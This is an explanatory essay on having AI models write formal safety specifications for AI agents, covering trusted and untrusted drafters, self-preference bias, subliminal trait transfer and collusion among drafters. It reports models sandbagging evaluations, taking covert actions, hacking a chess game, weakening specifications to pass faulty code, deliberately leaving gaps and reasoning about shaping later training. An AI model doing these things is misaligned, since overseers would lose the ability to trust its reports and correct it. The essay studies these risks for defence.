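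Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, with and without the barrier. The barrier made little difference for a file-reading agent, which the template suited well. The other agent retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template lacked fields for some of what it did. With the barrier, the model used one of the template's fields as a stand-in, so the property still restricted the agent's behaviour. Without the barrier, the model left that field empty because it did not match the code.

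The property then held trivially. A rule that every file on a list must lie inside the workspace is always true if the list is always empty. This vacuous property passed all three gates because they examine a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each safety property applies to something that can happen.

Seeing the code therefore caused a kind of harm that the barrier was not designed to prevent. But the evidence comes from four runs, and the barrier helped mainly because the model behind it could not tell that the template was unsuitable. With a worse template, the model could have written a property about the wrong thing for the same reason.

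### What shared weights can still carry

Moon and Varshney express the barrier's effect in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let *P* be the property, *I* the framework's code, *R* the interface contract with the template, and *θ* the weights of the model that writes the property. Because *P* depends only on *R* and *θ*,

MI(*P*; *I* | *R*, *θ*) = 0

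The vertical bar means "given". For a fixed contract and a fixed model, editing the code cannot change the property, so you can't learn anything about the code from the property. This is true by construction and would still be true if the same model had written the code.

The condition on *θ* therefore leaves out the dependence that matters most for related models. Suppose a model has learned in training that deletion means using the delete command. One copy writes code that guards only against that command, and another copy, behind the barrier, writes a property that forbids only that command. Neither has seen the other's work, and the equation holds, but the code and the property both miss other ways of deleting. Similarly, the two coins in the earlier example were independent once the condition was known, but they still landed tails together more often than they would have if they were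 independent overall.

The contract *R* is another route because a model writes it after reading the code. If the contract omits a kind of action, the model behind the barrier cannot know that the action exists.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, contains some evidence that blind spots can persist even when a model writes tests without seeing the program being tested. Four models wrote test suites from a written request alone. The researchers ran each suite on a correct program written by a person. If the model had also produced a wrong program for the same request, they ran the suite on that program too.

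| Model | Correct human programs that failed the model's tests | The model's own wrong programs that failed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 84% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 wrote tests that rejected correct human programs more often than they rejected the models' own incorrect programs. This is expected if a model misreads a request the same way when writing the code and the tests. But the other two models show the opposite pattern, and the numbers are small. Fable 5's figure of 13% comes from seven software projects, and its margin of error runs from 1% to 29%.

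### Freezing the rules early

A model that writes a specification can also weaken it later, when the code fails to satisfy it. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this while generating verified programs as training data. For each contest problem, a model first writes a contract in Dafny that states what the program may assume about its inputs and what results it must deliver. The system then freezes the contract, and a model writes a program to satisfy it. The finished program must keep every original guarantee and may add new ones, but it may not add assumptions. Freezing the contract prevents the model from weakening it or making its tests trivial.

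Freezing determines when the drafter must commit, whereas Moon and Varshney's barrier limits what the drafter can know beforehand. ATLAS has no such barrier, because a model derives the form of the contract's inputs and outputs from an existing Python solution. That does little harm when the solution is correct, but if it were faulty, the system could freeze a mistake into the contract.

ATLAS also tests for contracts that are too weak. Bakšys and colleagues added the test because models often wrote such contracts, and weakened them further while correcting errors. Suppose a program must recognise palindromes, so the correct answer for "aba" is yes. The system changes the answer to no and uses the verifier to check whether the contract still accepts it. If it does, the contract is too weak. A company could test a safety specification similarly, by describing an accident, such as a file of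 photographs that ends up empty, and checking that the specification forbids it. This would find only gaps that somebody had thought to test for.

### The cost of hiding the code

Wang and colleagues measured how seeing the code affects the specifications that models write. For the 500 correct programs, the verifier proved 18.5% of the specifications that models wrote from both the problem and the code. When the models saw only the problem and the program's signature, which names its inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 9.3%. It was highest, at 22.7%, when they saw only the code.

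A high figure does not necessarily mean the specifications are good, because a drafter that sees only the code can do little except describe it. One problem defined a growing diamond of cells step by step and asked how many cells it contains. The program used a short formula, which GPT-5.5, seeing only the code, repeated as its specification. The verifier accepted it at once. When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, it wrote the step-by-step definition into the specification. This version may have been more faithful to the problem, but the verifier could not prove that the formula agreed with it.

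Most of the loss came from programs with loops. To prove anything about a loop, the verifier needs a statement that stays true on every pass, and nobody can write one without knowing the loop's variables. With the code hidden, the verifier proved only 5 of 1,179 specifications for programs with loops. For programs without loops, it proved 42%, compared with 57% when the models saw both the problem and the code.

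This part of the drawback arises when a model builds the proof, not when it writes the property. Moon and Varshney avoid much of it by hiding the code only while a model writes the property and showing it to the model that builds the proof. Runs without this barrier used 25–56% more tokens.

Asking a model to think about the requirement first is a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues tried a two-stage method in which a model reasoned from the problem alone, then wrote the specification with the code in view. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 to 680, while the number of proved specifications for correct programs fell from 277 to 248. Several rounds of revision, with feedback from the verifier and a model acting as judge, raised these numbers to 799 and 364. But GPT-5.5 wrote slightly fewer faithful specifications for faulty programs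 after revision. A model that can see the code may respond to a failed proof by changing the specification to match the faulty code more closely.

A drafter without the code may also write rules that are too strict. Many correct human programs failed the tests in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, probably because the models guessed at details the request left open. In a safety specification, such guesses would stop an agent from doing harmless work, and people would then want to loosen the rules.

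### Assuming that the agent may do anything

Moon and Varshney prove that the framework is safe whatever the agent chooses, so a drafter that cannot see the agent has much less need to foresee what it will do. In their Dafny code, the AI is a procedure with no body, and the verifier must allow for every action it could return. Verification researchers call such an unrestricted value "havoc".

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework, one simple and one detailed. Dafny first proves that the simple version obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. It then proves that each step of the detailed version corresponds to a step of the simple one with the same action, and that safety carries over from the simple version to the detailed one. The detailed version therefore also obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The proof does not depend on the agent's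 training, intelligence or motives, so it covers a hostile agent as well as a careless one.

Suppose the coding agent's framework offers actions for reading, writing and deleting files, and the policy requires that nothing outside the project folder changes. The verifier must check every possible write, including one that replaces a file with an empty one, so nobody has to predict that a full disk will lead the agent to do this. In the covariance formula, the agent's tendency to do harm no longer matters for anything the policy forbids.

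It still matters for anything the policy fails to forbid. If the drafter writes only that the agent must not delete files, the verifier will check the same empty file and correctly report that the policy allows it. Moon and Varshney call this a property-completeness gap, and a blind spot shared by the drafter and the agent would produce such a gap.

The guarantee also depends on every outside effect passing through the framework's listed actions. If the agent can reach the file system another way, such as through a bug in the operating system, the proof does not apply. The proof also offers little protection if an approved tool can run arbitrary commands. And a policy about actions cannot require an agent to be truthful, because truthfulness depends on what the agent's words mean.

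A drafter has less to overlook when an agent can take only a few kinds of action. An agent that can only read files cannot erase their contents, even if nobody anticipated that danger. However, PocketFlow's interface has just four kinds of action, and a useful coding agent needs many more. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works for larger frameworks.

### Rules that come from somewhere else

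When Anthropic and its partner Theorem verified 123 open-source libraries, Claude wrote the formal properties but took them from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Using existing tests limits the effect of Claude's blind spots but does not remove it. Anthropic reports that Claude patched bugs in some of the libraries before proving them safe, so in those cases Claude wrote part of the code as well as the property and the proof. The proof checker would catch an invalid proof, and the fuzz test would constrain the property, but neither would reveal a danger that the fuzz test did not cover.

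In another project, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, people write a generator once and it produces a specification for each new task, so the human effort stays constant however many tasks there are. The project translates material from the proof language Rocq into Lean, and every task has the same standard, which is that the translation must match the original. A coding agent's tasks have no such common standard. A gap in the generator would also reappear in every specification it produced.

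### The same model or another one?

No published experiment appears to have compared how many gaps related and unrelated models leave when they write formal specifications for the same AI system. The closest comparisons involve software tests, and they provide little evidence that a different model is automatically better.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small software services and tests for them. Claude's original tests found 85.1% of 46 deliberately planted faults. A fresh copy of Claude, with no access to the first copy's conversation, wrote tests that found 95.4%. Tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote under the same conditions found 85.1%. The fresh copy was also better at noticing questions that the written requirements left open.

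With only one pair of models, the difference may reflect ability or effort, and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens. A more serious limitation here is that Claude made no mistakes in these services. The planted faults came from the researchers and from other companies' models. The experiment therefore shows that a fresh copy tests things the first copy neglected, but it could not show whether the fresh copy would miss Claude's own mistakes.

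In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used mistakes the models themselves had made. Four models repaired programs whose behaviour had changed after software updates, and each also wrote inputs for testing the repairs. The researchers then tried every model's inputs on every model's wrong repairs. On average, a model's inputs failed to catch 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of another model's. Both averages weight each model equally as a writer of inputs and as a repairer, so differences in ability should largely cancel out.

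This comparison also has limits. Chen and colleagues made it after seeing their main results, and it rests on 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model. The models supplied only the inputs, and the original program, running on the old software, supplied the correct results, so a model that misjudged a result could not invalidate the test.

Good information made a much larger difference. Ordinary inputs let through 41% of all the wrong repairs that were possible in the study. Adding one unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the update's release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. In a separate run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, one of the four models, wrote up to three inputs using only the release notes and the requirements, and reduced it to 7%. Records of how an agent's tools have changed or failed may similarly help a drafter more than coming from a different model family would.

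Researchers can easily mistake a technical fault for the benefit of using another model. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an early analysis in which critics from a different provider seemed far better at improving tests. Almost all of the effect came from an output limit that cut off the wordier model's replies.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) helps explain why same-model inputs did no worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Models wrote programs and then tests for them. When a model supplied only the test inputs and a correct program supplied the expected results, the models' programs scored up to 5% higher than on the official tests. When the model also supplied the expected results, they scored up to 40% higher. These tests still caught some errors, but they were much more likely to pass the model's own mistakes. A company that has only a related drafter might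 therefore use it to suggest dangerous situations, but rely on people or accident records to determine which outcomes the specification should forbid.

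## Trusted and untrusted models as drafters

A related model can help by suggesting dangerous situations only if it reports the ones it thinks of. The gaps discussed so far could all have been unintentional. Deliberate omissions need different treatment, because accident records may help a drafter that forgets a case, but a drafter that wants to conceal the case can read them and still leave it out.

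Research on how models judge their own work is relevant to whether a drafter would favour related models, and research on how traits pass between models to whether it would share the agent's aims.

### How weak is weak enough?

Safety researchers call a model trusted if it is too weak to deceive its overseers effectively, and untrusted if it is capable enough that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The labels depend on capability, so an untrusted model may be honest, and a trusted one may have bad aims it can't pursue in secret.

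In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested models for deception by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Leaving a known danger out of a specification would count. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After OpenAI trained both models to read and reason about written principles against scheming before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. OpenAI warns that part of the drop may have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

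Even a rate of zero would not make o3 a trusted model in this sense, because the tests measure how often a model deceives, not whether it could. To show that a model is too weak to deceive, a developer has to measure its abilities, such as whether it can keep a plan going over many steps or work out what its overseers will check. But a capable model can hide its abilities. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists cases in which GPT-5 deliberately did badly in an evaluation so that nobody would remove its capabilities.

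A developer can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities by training it on the task and testing it again, since a model that still fails after many worked examples probably can't do the task. Evidence of weakness is also more convincing if the model performs poorly on all tasks, including those where it has no reason to underperform. Measured weakness is therefore most reliable for small, old models and least reliable for models near the boundary between trusted and untrusted. Unfortunately, a company would most like to use the models near that boundary, because they write better specifications.

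Trust also depends on the task. A drafter that leaves out a clause doesn't have to defend a false statement or keep a story consistent, so omission may take less skill than most deception. A model too weak to fake a set of accounts could still leave one line out of a specification.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studies self-preference, defined as a model rating its own writing above other writing that people consider equally good. All three models tested could tell their own outputs from others' more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell in proportion. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. A drafter might therefore write looser constraints for an agent it recognised as a related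 model.

Later work suggests that recognition matters less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models ranked it. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the study describes the effect as an affinity for a certain kind of output. Familiarity is a likely source of that affinity. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research showing that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

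Self-preference is also hard to separate from good judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model competing with a much weaker one should prefer its own answers, because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used a method meant to avoid this problem to measure the bias in 20 models. Eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own output most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. A copy of the agent therefore won't necessarily be lenient.

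If a drafter comes from the agent's family, it matters whether models favour their relatives. In one experiment in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which used four families of open models, models scored their relatives' output 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though no model scored its own. *CAREBench* (2026) found a modest effect across 7,489 judgements of whether a reply met child-safety standards. Models were less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own family, even after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and each replying model's quality. The effect was too small to change the overall ranking of the models much.

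Those judges mostly relied on general impressions, whereas a specification is more like a marking scheme. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that used such a scheme to grade answers to health questions, criterion by criterion. Some models still overrated their own answers, although the Llama family showed no strong bias. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. It was stronger on negative criteria, which describe something an answer should not do, and most safety constraints take this form.

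If the specification is formal, this bias cannot affect the final check, because the verifier is an ordinary program with no preferences. It can only enter earlier, when a model decides what to forbid. A related drafter may find the agent's reasons for emptying a file natural, and so not forbid it. This is a reason to expect some leniency, like the leniency toward similar models that Goel and colleagues measured, but it is far from being evidence that models protect their relatives on purpose. Such a drafter leaves the gap because it shares the agent's mistake, not because the gap serves an aim of its own.

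A drafter from another company may be lenient too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-examined data in which models chose between texts, and found that the models favored model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

### Traits that travel in lists of numbers

Two models could come to share an aim without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then often says "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

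Part of the explanation is mathematical, and applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let *v* be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait, and *ε* the small distance they moved. For any given input, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *εJv*. If the student takes one training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by *ηεJ*ᵀ*Jv*, and the part of that movement along *v* is proportional to

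*ηε*|*Jv*|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the expression is no longer a square and can have either sign.

This suggests that subliminal learning should be strongest between close relatives. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested that in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using two suites of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared each student with controls that had learned from teachers without the preference. The table shows the share of runs in which a student beat every control and, for those runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal. In the second row, the Pythia models were pretrained on the same text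 in a different order, and the OLMo models on different text.

| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Same random weights before pretraining, different pretraining | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Different random weights, same pretraining data | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Both different | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

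A drafter and an agent fine-tuned from the same base model belong in the first row, where the effect is by far the largest, though it is also present in the other rows. Tang and colleagues even found transfer between Pythia and OLMo models in 14% of runs.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether traits cross between model families at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from zero before training. The same paper cites research in which traits crossed between families when the teacher wrote ordinary text instead of numbers.

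*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for cheating, a more harmful trait than a fondness for cats. The researchers altered a Qwen model's internal activity so that it cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the record of the board. They then trained unaltered copies of the model on number sequences generated by the cheating model. The copies tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for copies trained on numbers from teachers that had not learned to cheat. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training only on numbers from this teacher, its students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none of the others, so a test without women's names would have missed the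 habit.

Both results depended on favourable conditions. In the chess experiment, for instance, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile, because they found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out, not far above its starting rate of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, transferred a preference while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the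 whole explanation.

One model can pass a trait to another through scores as well as text. Developers often have one model score another's attempts and train the second model to earn higher scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write nonsense syllables or numbers, which a judge model that favored a particular animal then scored. In 17 of the 46 usable versions of the experiment, the student's preferences shifted by a tiny but measurable amount toward the judge's animal. In these cases, the judge and student shared a base model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in other model families or from larger judges, even those in the student's own family.

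The last result is reassuring about smaller models from the agent's family that had their own pretraining runs, because hidden traits seem to pass to them much less readily than to copies of the agent. A copy can share the agent's aims without a subliminal channel, because it starts out with whatever aims the shared base model already has. The channel matters most when a company uses one model to write or score training data for both the drafter and the agent.

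### Reasoning about the next model

A model might also shape related models on purpose. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), published by Apollo Research in October, reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. It considered, for example, that a misaligned action might earn a reward and so become more likely in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. The tests did not mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit the behaviour.

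In *Misaligned!*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's estimate that this reasoning appeared in one or two cases per thousand runs, in tests for cheating and for resistance to shutdown. Mowshowitz is not surprised that a model that knows enough about training would think this way. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals and act on them later.

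Tests of a drafter's motives are weaker if the drafter considers how developers will use its answers, because it may answer a test differently from a real request. Højmark and Newman suspect that this attention to how answers will be used grew out of metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its task will be graded. OpenAI has reported that this reasoning became so elaborate in one of its experimental models that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in a test.

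A specification can also influence later models directly, because an agent trained within its limits will learn to treat whatever it permits as normal. A drafter that reasons as GLM-5.3 did could foresee this, but nobody has reported a model leaving a gap in a specification to influence later models. GLM-5.3 was thinking about its own behaviour in tests, not writing rules for another system.

### One constitution for drafter and agent

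Developers also openly give their models common aims. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the document is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, although Claude may not always live up to it. The constitution is a long explanation in ordinary English, so no verifier can check an action against it.

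If a drafter and an agent are both Claude models that Anthropic trained on its constitution, their values have a common source. Where the training works, this is good, because independent motives are worth having only if some of them might be bad. Under the constitution, Claude should give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, and a drafter that accepted this would not deliberately leave a gap in the constraints for anyone.

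A shared constitution can also produce shared failures. If it barely covers a kind of harm, both models may fail to learn to look for it. If training distorts one of its principles, it may do so in the same way for both. Suppose both models learned that an agent should avoid bothering people with small matters. The agent might empty a file without asking, and the drafter might decide that a rule requiring the agent to ask would be a nuisance. Each would be acting consistently with the constitution as it had learned it.

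*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so earlier Claude models helped write guidance used to train later ones. People led the work, and the list does not show how much the models contributed.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will carry over into much more capable ones by default. If so, an agent and an older drafter could share values even if the company has rewritten its guidelines in between. But two models from the same developer may not share a constitution. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A company using a specialised Claude model as its drafter would have to find out which guidance had shaped it.

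### Four ways to assign the work

The company with the coding agent could choose among at least four arrangements. For each, it needs to know whether the drafter might leave a gap deliberately and whether it might leave one by mistake.

| Arrangement | On purpose? | By mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent drafts | Possible, and any bad aim is probably the agent's too | Likely, often where the agent itself goes wrong |
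| A weaker model of the same family drafts | Unlikely to succeed | Likely, because it shares some misunderstandings and knows less |
| A strong model from another developer drafts | Possible, but less likely to suit the agent's aims | Less likely to coincide with the agent's errors, though many still will |
| An untrusted model drafts and a trusted one reviews | Possible, with some chance that the reviewer notices | Likely wherever both models overlook the case |

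In theory, a copy of the agent is the worst choice of drafter. Making it the drafter changes its instructions but not its weights, so if training gave the agent a harmful aim, the copy probably has it too. The copy could share that aim without communicating with the agent or feeling any loyalty to it. Chang and colleagues' experiment with shared pretraining runs suggests that a copy's mistakes also overlap most with the agent's.

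Using a weaker related model as the drafter removes most of the worry about motives, because it probably couldn't hide a harmful aim in a convincing specification. But a weaker model is no more likely to notice that overwriting a file destroys its contents. A company that calls such a drafter "trusted" may also be tempted to trust the specification, though it has only established that any gaps are probably unintentional.

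Suppose a copy would permit 45% of the agent's harms by mistake and the weaker relative 55%, but a copy with a harmful aim would permit all of them. If every harm is equally bad, the weaker relative is the better choice only if the copy has more than about an 18% chance of having such an aim. If a harm that gets through a deliberate gap is a hundred times worse than an accident, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. People who agree about how often models make mistakes may therefore still disagree about which drafter is safer, only because they disagree about how likely a harmful aim is and how much damage it could do.

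Using a strong model from another developer as the drafter mostly helps to avoid shared mistakes. It had a different pretraining run and may have learned, for example, that emptying a file is a way of deleting it. A different origin is weaker protection against bad motives. It makes the drafter and agent less likely to have the same aim, and the evidence on subliminal learning mostly supports this, but the outside model is also untrusted and could have harmful aims of its own. The company using it usually can't inspect its weights or training data, and so knows less about those aims than about its own agent's.

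Adding a trusted reviewer lets the company use a capable drafter without relying entirely on its honesty. Suppose the drafter omits 45% of what it should forbid, and a reviewer too weak to write the specification catches 30% of those omissions. The specification then misses about 32%, compared with 55% if the weaker relative drafted it alone. The reviewer's origin matters as well as its weakness. If it shares the drafter's blind spots and catches only 5% of the omissions, the specification still misses about 43%.

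These figures apply only to unintentional omissions. If the drafter leaves gaps on purpose, they won't be random, so the reviewer's average record is weak evidence that it would catch them. Checking the draft against past accidents would help here too, because then neither model has to find the gaps unaided.

### The case for a close relative

A close relative of the agent still has advantages as a drafter. If the agent is among the strongest models available, only a few others are competent enough to write a good formal specification for it, and a copy is one of them. The experiments with software tests also gave little reason to think that a different model is automatically better.

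A related model may also be able to predict the agent's habits. If the company asks a copy of the coding agent what it would do about a full disk, the copy may answer that it would empty the largest file it could find. A model from another company might never suggest this, because it would have solved the problem differently. The answer is useful even if the copy doesn't recognise the action as harmful, because someone else can decide whether to forbid it. The company can also check the answer by watching the copy work in a sealed environment.

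The drafter's situation also differs from the agent's, even if their weights are identical. The agent is working to finish a job, while the drafter only has to consider what could go wrong. If the agent empties files through inattention, a copy with time to consider the question may well catch the problem, but more time won't help if the model would still judge on reflection that an emptied file exists.

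This case depends on the company having good reason to think that the agent's aims are harmless. The copy's account of its habits is valuable because the copy resembles the agent, but a copy with a harmful aim would know just as much and have a reason to withhold some of it. Watching the copy in a sealed environment gives some protection, but only if the copy behaves there as the agent does in use. Update-aware reasoning of the kind seen in GLM-5.3 puts that in doubt.

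## Using several different drafters

A company that is unsure of its drafter's aims, or of its ability to foresee problems, can have several models write specifications for the same agent and build the final rules from all of them. A gap in one draft then does harm only if it remains in the final rules. How often that happens depends on how much the drafters differ and how the company combines their work.

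### Making collusion difficult

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust individually. He first made the argument in a technical report, repeated it in 2022 and updated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He was responding to the view that highly capable systems checking one another would inevitably collude against the people overseeing them. For drafters, collusion would mean all leaving the same gap on purpose.

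Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, such as a few similar systems that can communicate freely, then reverses each one. The right-hand column below applies the reversed conditions to drafters.

| Collusion is harder when | What a company could do |
|---|---|
| There are many systems | Ask five models for drafts instead of two |
| One defector can spoil the plan | Forbid whatever any draft forbids, so that a single honest draft closes the gap |
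| The systems have different histories and opposed objectives | Use several developers' models, and reward one model for finding gaps in another's draft |
| Communication is limited | Have each drafter work alone |
| Each system decides once and sees little of what the others do | Ask for one draft and never report what became of it |
| The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Keep each drafter from learning which other models are drafting |

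Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind can prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. But a company needs to know whether its own arrangement works. Critics reply that systems much cleverer than their overseers may find an unanticipated way to cooperate if they would all gain from it. They might not even need to communicate if they can predict one another well enough. This is easiest to imagine for copies of one model. Two copies that receive the same request will tend to make the same choice, so for this purpose they count as one drafter. Drexler's argument is also weaker for two drafters than for twenty.

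Drexler's argument is about motives, but a more important limitation for most companies today is that drafters can make the same mistake without coordinating. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes this objection about AI agents in general, warning that agreement among models with similar training data may mean only that "they're all wrong in the same way".

### Forbid whatever any draft forbids

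The strictest way to combine drafts is to keep every prohibition that appears in any of them. The verifier then allows an action only if every draft allows it.

In the worked example, a close relative of the agent wrote a draft that permitted 5% of harms in easy situations and 60% in hard ones, and harm got through at a rate of 0.0309. If the company asks the same model for a second draft, and its omissions are independent of the first draft's within each type of situation, both drafts permit a harm in 0.25% of easy cases (0.05 × 0.05) and 36% of hard ones (0.6 × 0.6). The rate of harm then falls to 0.0180. If an unrelated model that omits 10.5% of cases evenly writes the second draft instead, the rate falls to 0.0032 (0.0309 × 0.105). Both models omit the same share of cases on average, but the combined rules let through more than five times as much harm when the relative writes the second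 draft.

The table adds two less impressive strangers from the earlier calculations.

| Second draft | Harm let through if used alone | Harm let through with the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Same related model | 0.0309 | 0.0180 |
| Unrelated, omits 30% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones | 0.0304 | 0.0153 |
| Unrelated, omits 40% evenly | 0.0272 | 0.0124 |
| Unrelated, omits 10.5% evenly | 0.0071 | 0.0032 |

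The drafter in the last row is unusually good, because it omits only 10.5% of the hard cases that the related model mostly misses. A company that could find such a model should have used it from the start. A draft from a typical unrelated model, which also does worse on hard cases, helps only slightly more than a second draft from a related model.

Weak drafters can still be useful under this rule, because adding a draft never removes a prohibition that a better draft contains. An unrelated model that omits 58% of harms evenly would be a poor sole drafter, but as a second drafter it is as useful as the related model.

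The figure of 0.0180 is probably optimistic. If the related model omits a ban on overwriting from only some of its drafts, a second draft will often include it. But if the model consistently treats overwriting as harmless, every draft will permit it, and the rate for that kind of harm won't fall. Even under the optimistic assumption, the company would need six related drafts to do better than the pair with the good stranger.

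Under this rule, the combined specification also keeps every draft's mistaken prohibitions. Suppose each draft wrongly forbids 1% of harmless actions, and a typical job takes 50 actions. With one draft, the agent can finish about 61% of jobs without a mistaken block. With two drafts whose mistakes are independent, it can finish 37%, and with six such drafts only 5%. Related drafts would block fewer jobs by mistake, because many of their mistaken prohibitions would overlap. The differences that make a second drafter useful therefore also increase the number of jobs blocked by mistake.

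Drafts can also conflict. One might require the agent to record every change in a log outside the project folder, while another might forbid it from writing anything outside that folder. Any change to a file would then break one of the two rules. A program can detect this kind of contradiction, but someone has to decide which rule to drop.

### Taking a majority

If three drafters each write a specification and the verifier forbids only what at least two of them forbid, almost no mistaken prohibitions remain. In the example, the verifier would forbid about 0.03% of harmless actions if the drafters' mistakes were independent.

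Majority voting can make the specification less safe than a single draft would. Voting worked fairly well among the coding agents' programs because most of them were right on most inputs. In the hard situations of the worked example, however, each related draft permits harm 60% of the time, so a majority of three permits it 65% of the time. The overall rate of permitted harm is then 0.0325, slightly higher than with one draft.

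With majority voting, weak drafters can make a panel perform worse than its best member. Suppose the panel combines two drafts from related models with one from an unrelated model whose omission rate is only 10.5%. The related drafts often outvote the unrelated one in the cases it handles better, so harm gets through at a rate of 0.0207, compared with 0.0071 for the unrelated draft alone. A majority vote therefore suits clauses that most drafters get right, and a company can't assume that most drafters will get clauses about rare dangers right.

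### Sending disagreements to a person

A company can also let the agent act when all drafts permit an action, block it when all of them forbid it, and ask a person when they disagree. If the person always decides correctly, this protects as well as the strictest rule and removes nearly all mistaken prohibitions. In the example with the good stranger, the person would have to judge a disputed harm in about 3% of situations. If the person wrongly approved one in ten of these harms, the rate at which harm gets through would double, from 0.0032 to 0.0064.

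Disagreements between drafts take less effort to settle before the agent starts work. When both drafts are formal, a program can search for an action that one allows and the other forbids, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for comparing candidate specifications. It might find that draft A permits replacing a file with an empty one and draft B doesn't. A person can then decide the question once, for every file. Ghanem cautions that people who read a machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of the machine. The person should therefore see the action before seeing the drafts' answers.

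Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models is a useful warning of error. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They measured how improbable the answer's words were under the second model. On a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The answering model's own uncertainty did so 59% of the time, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

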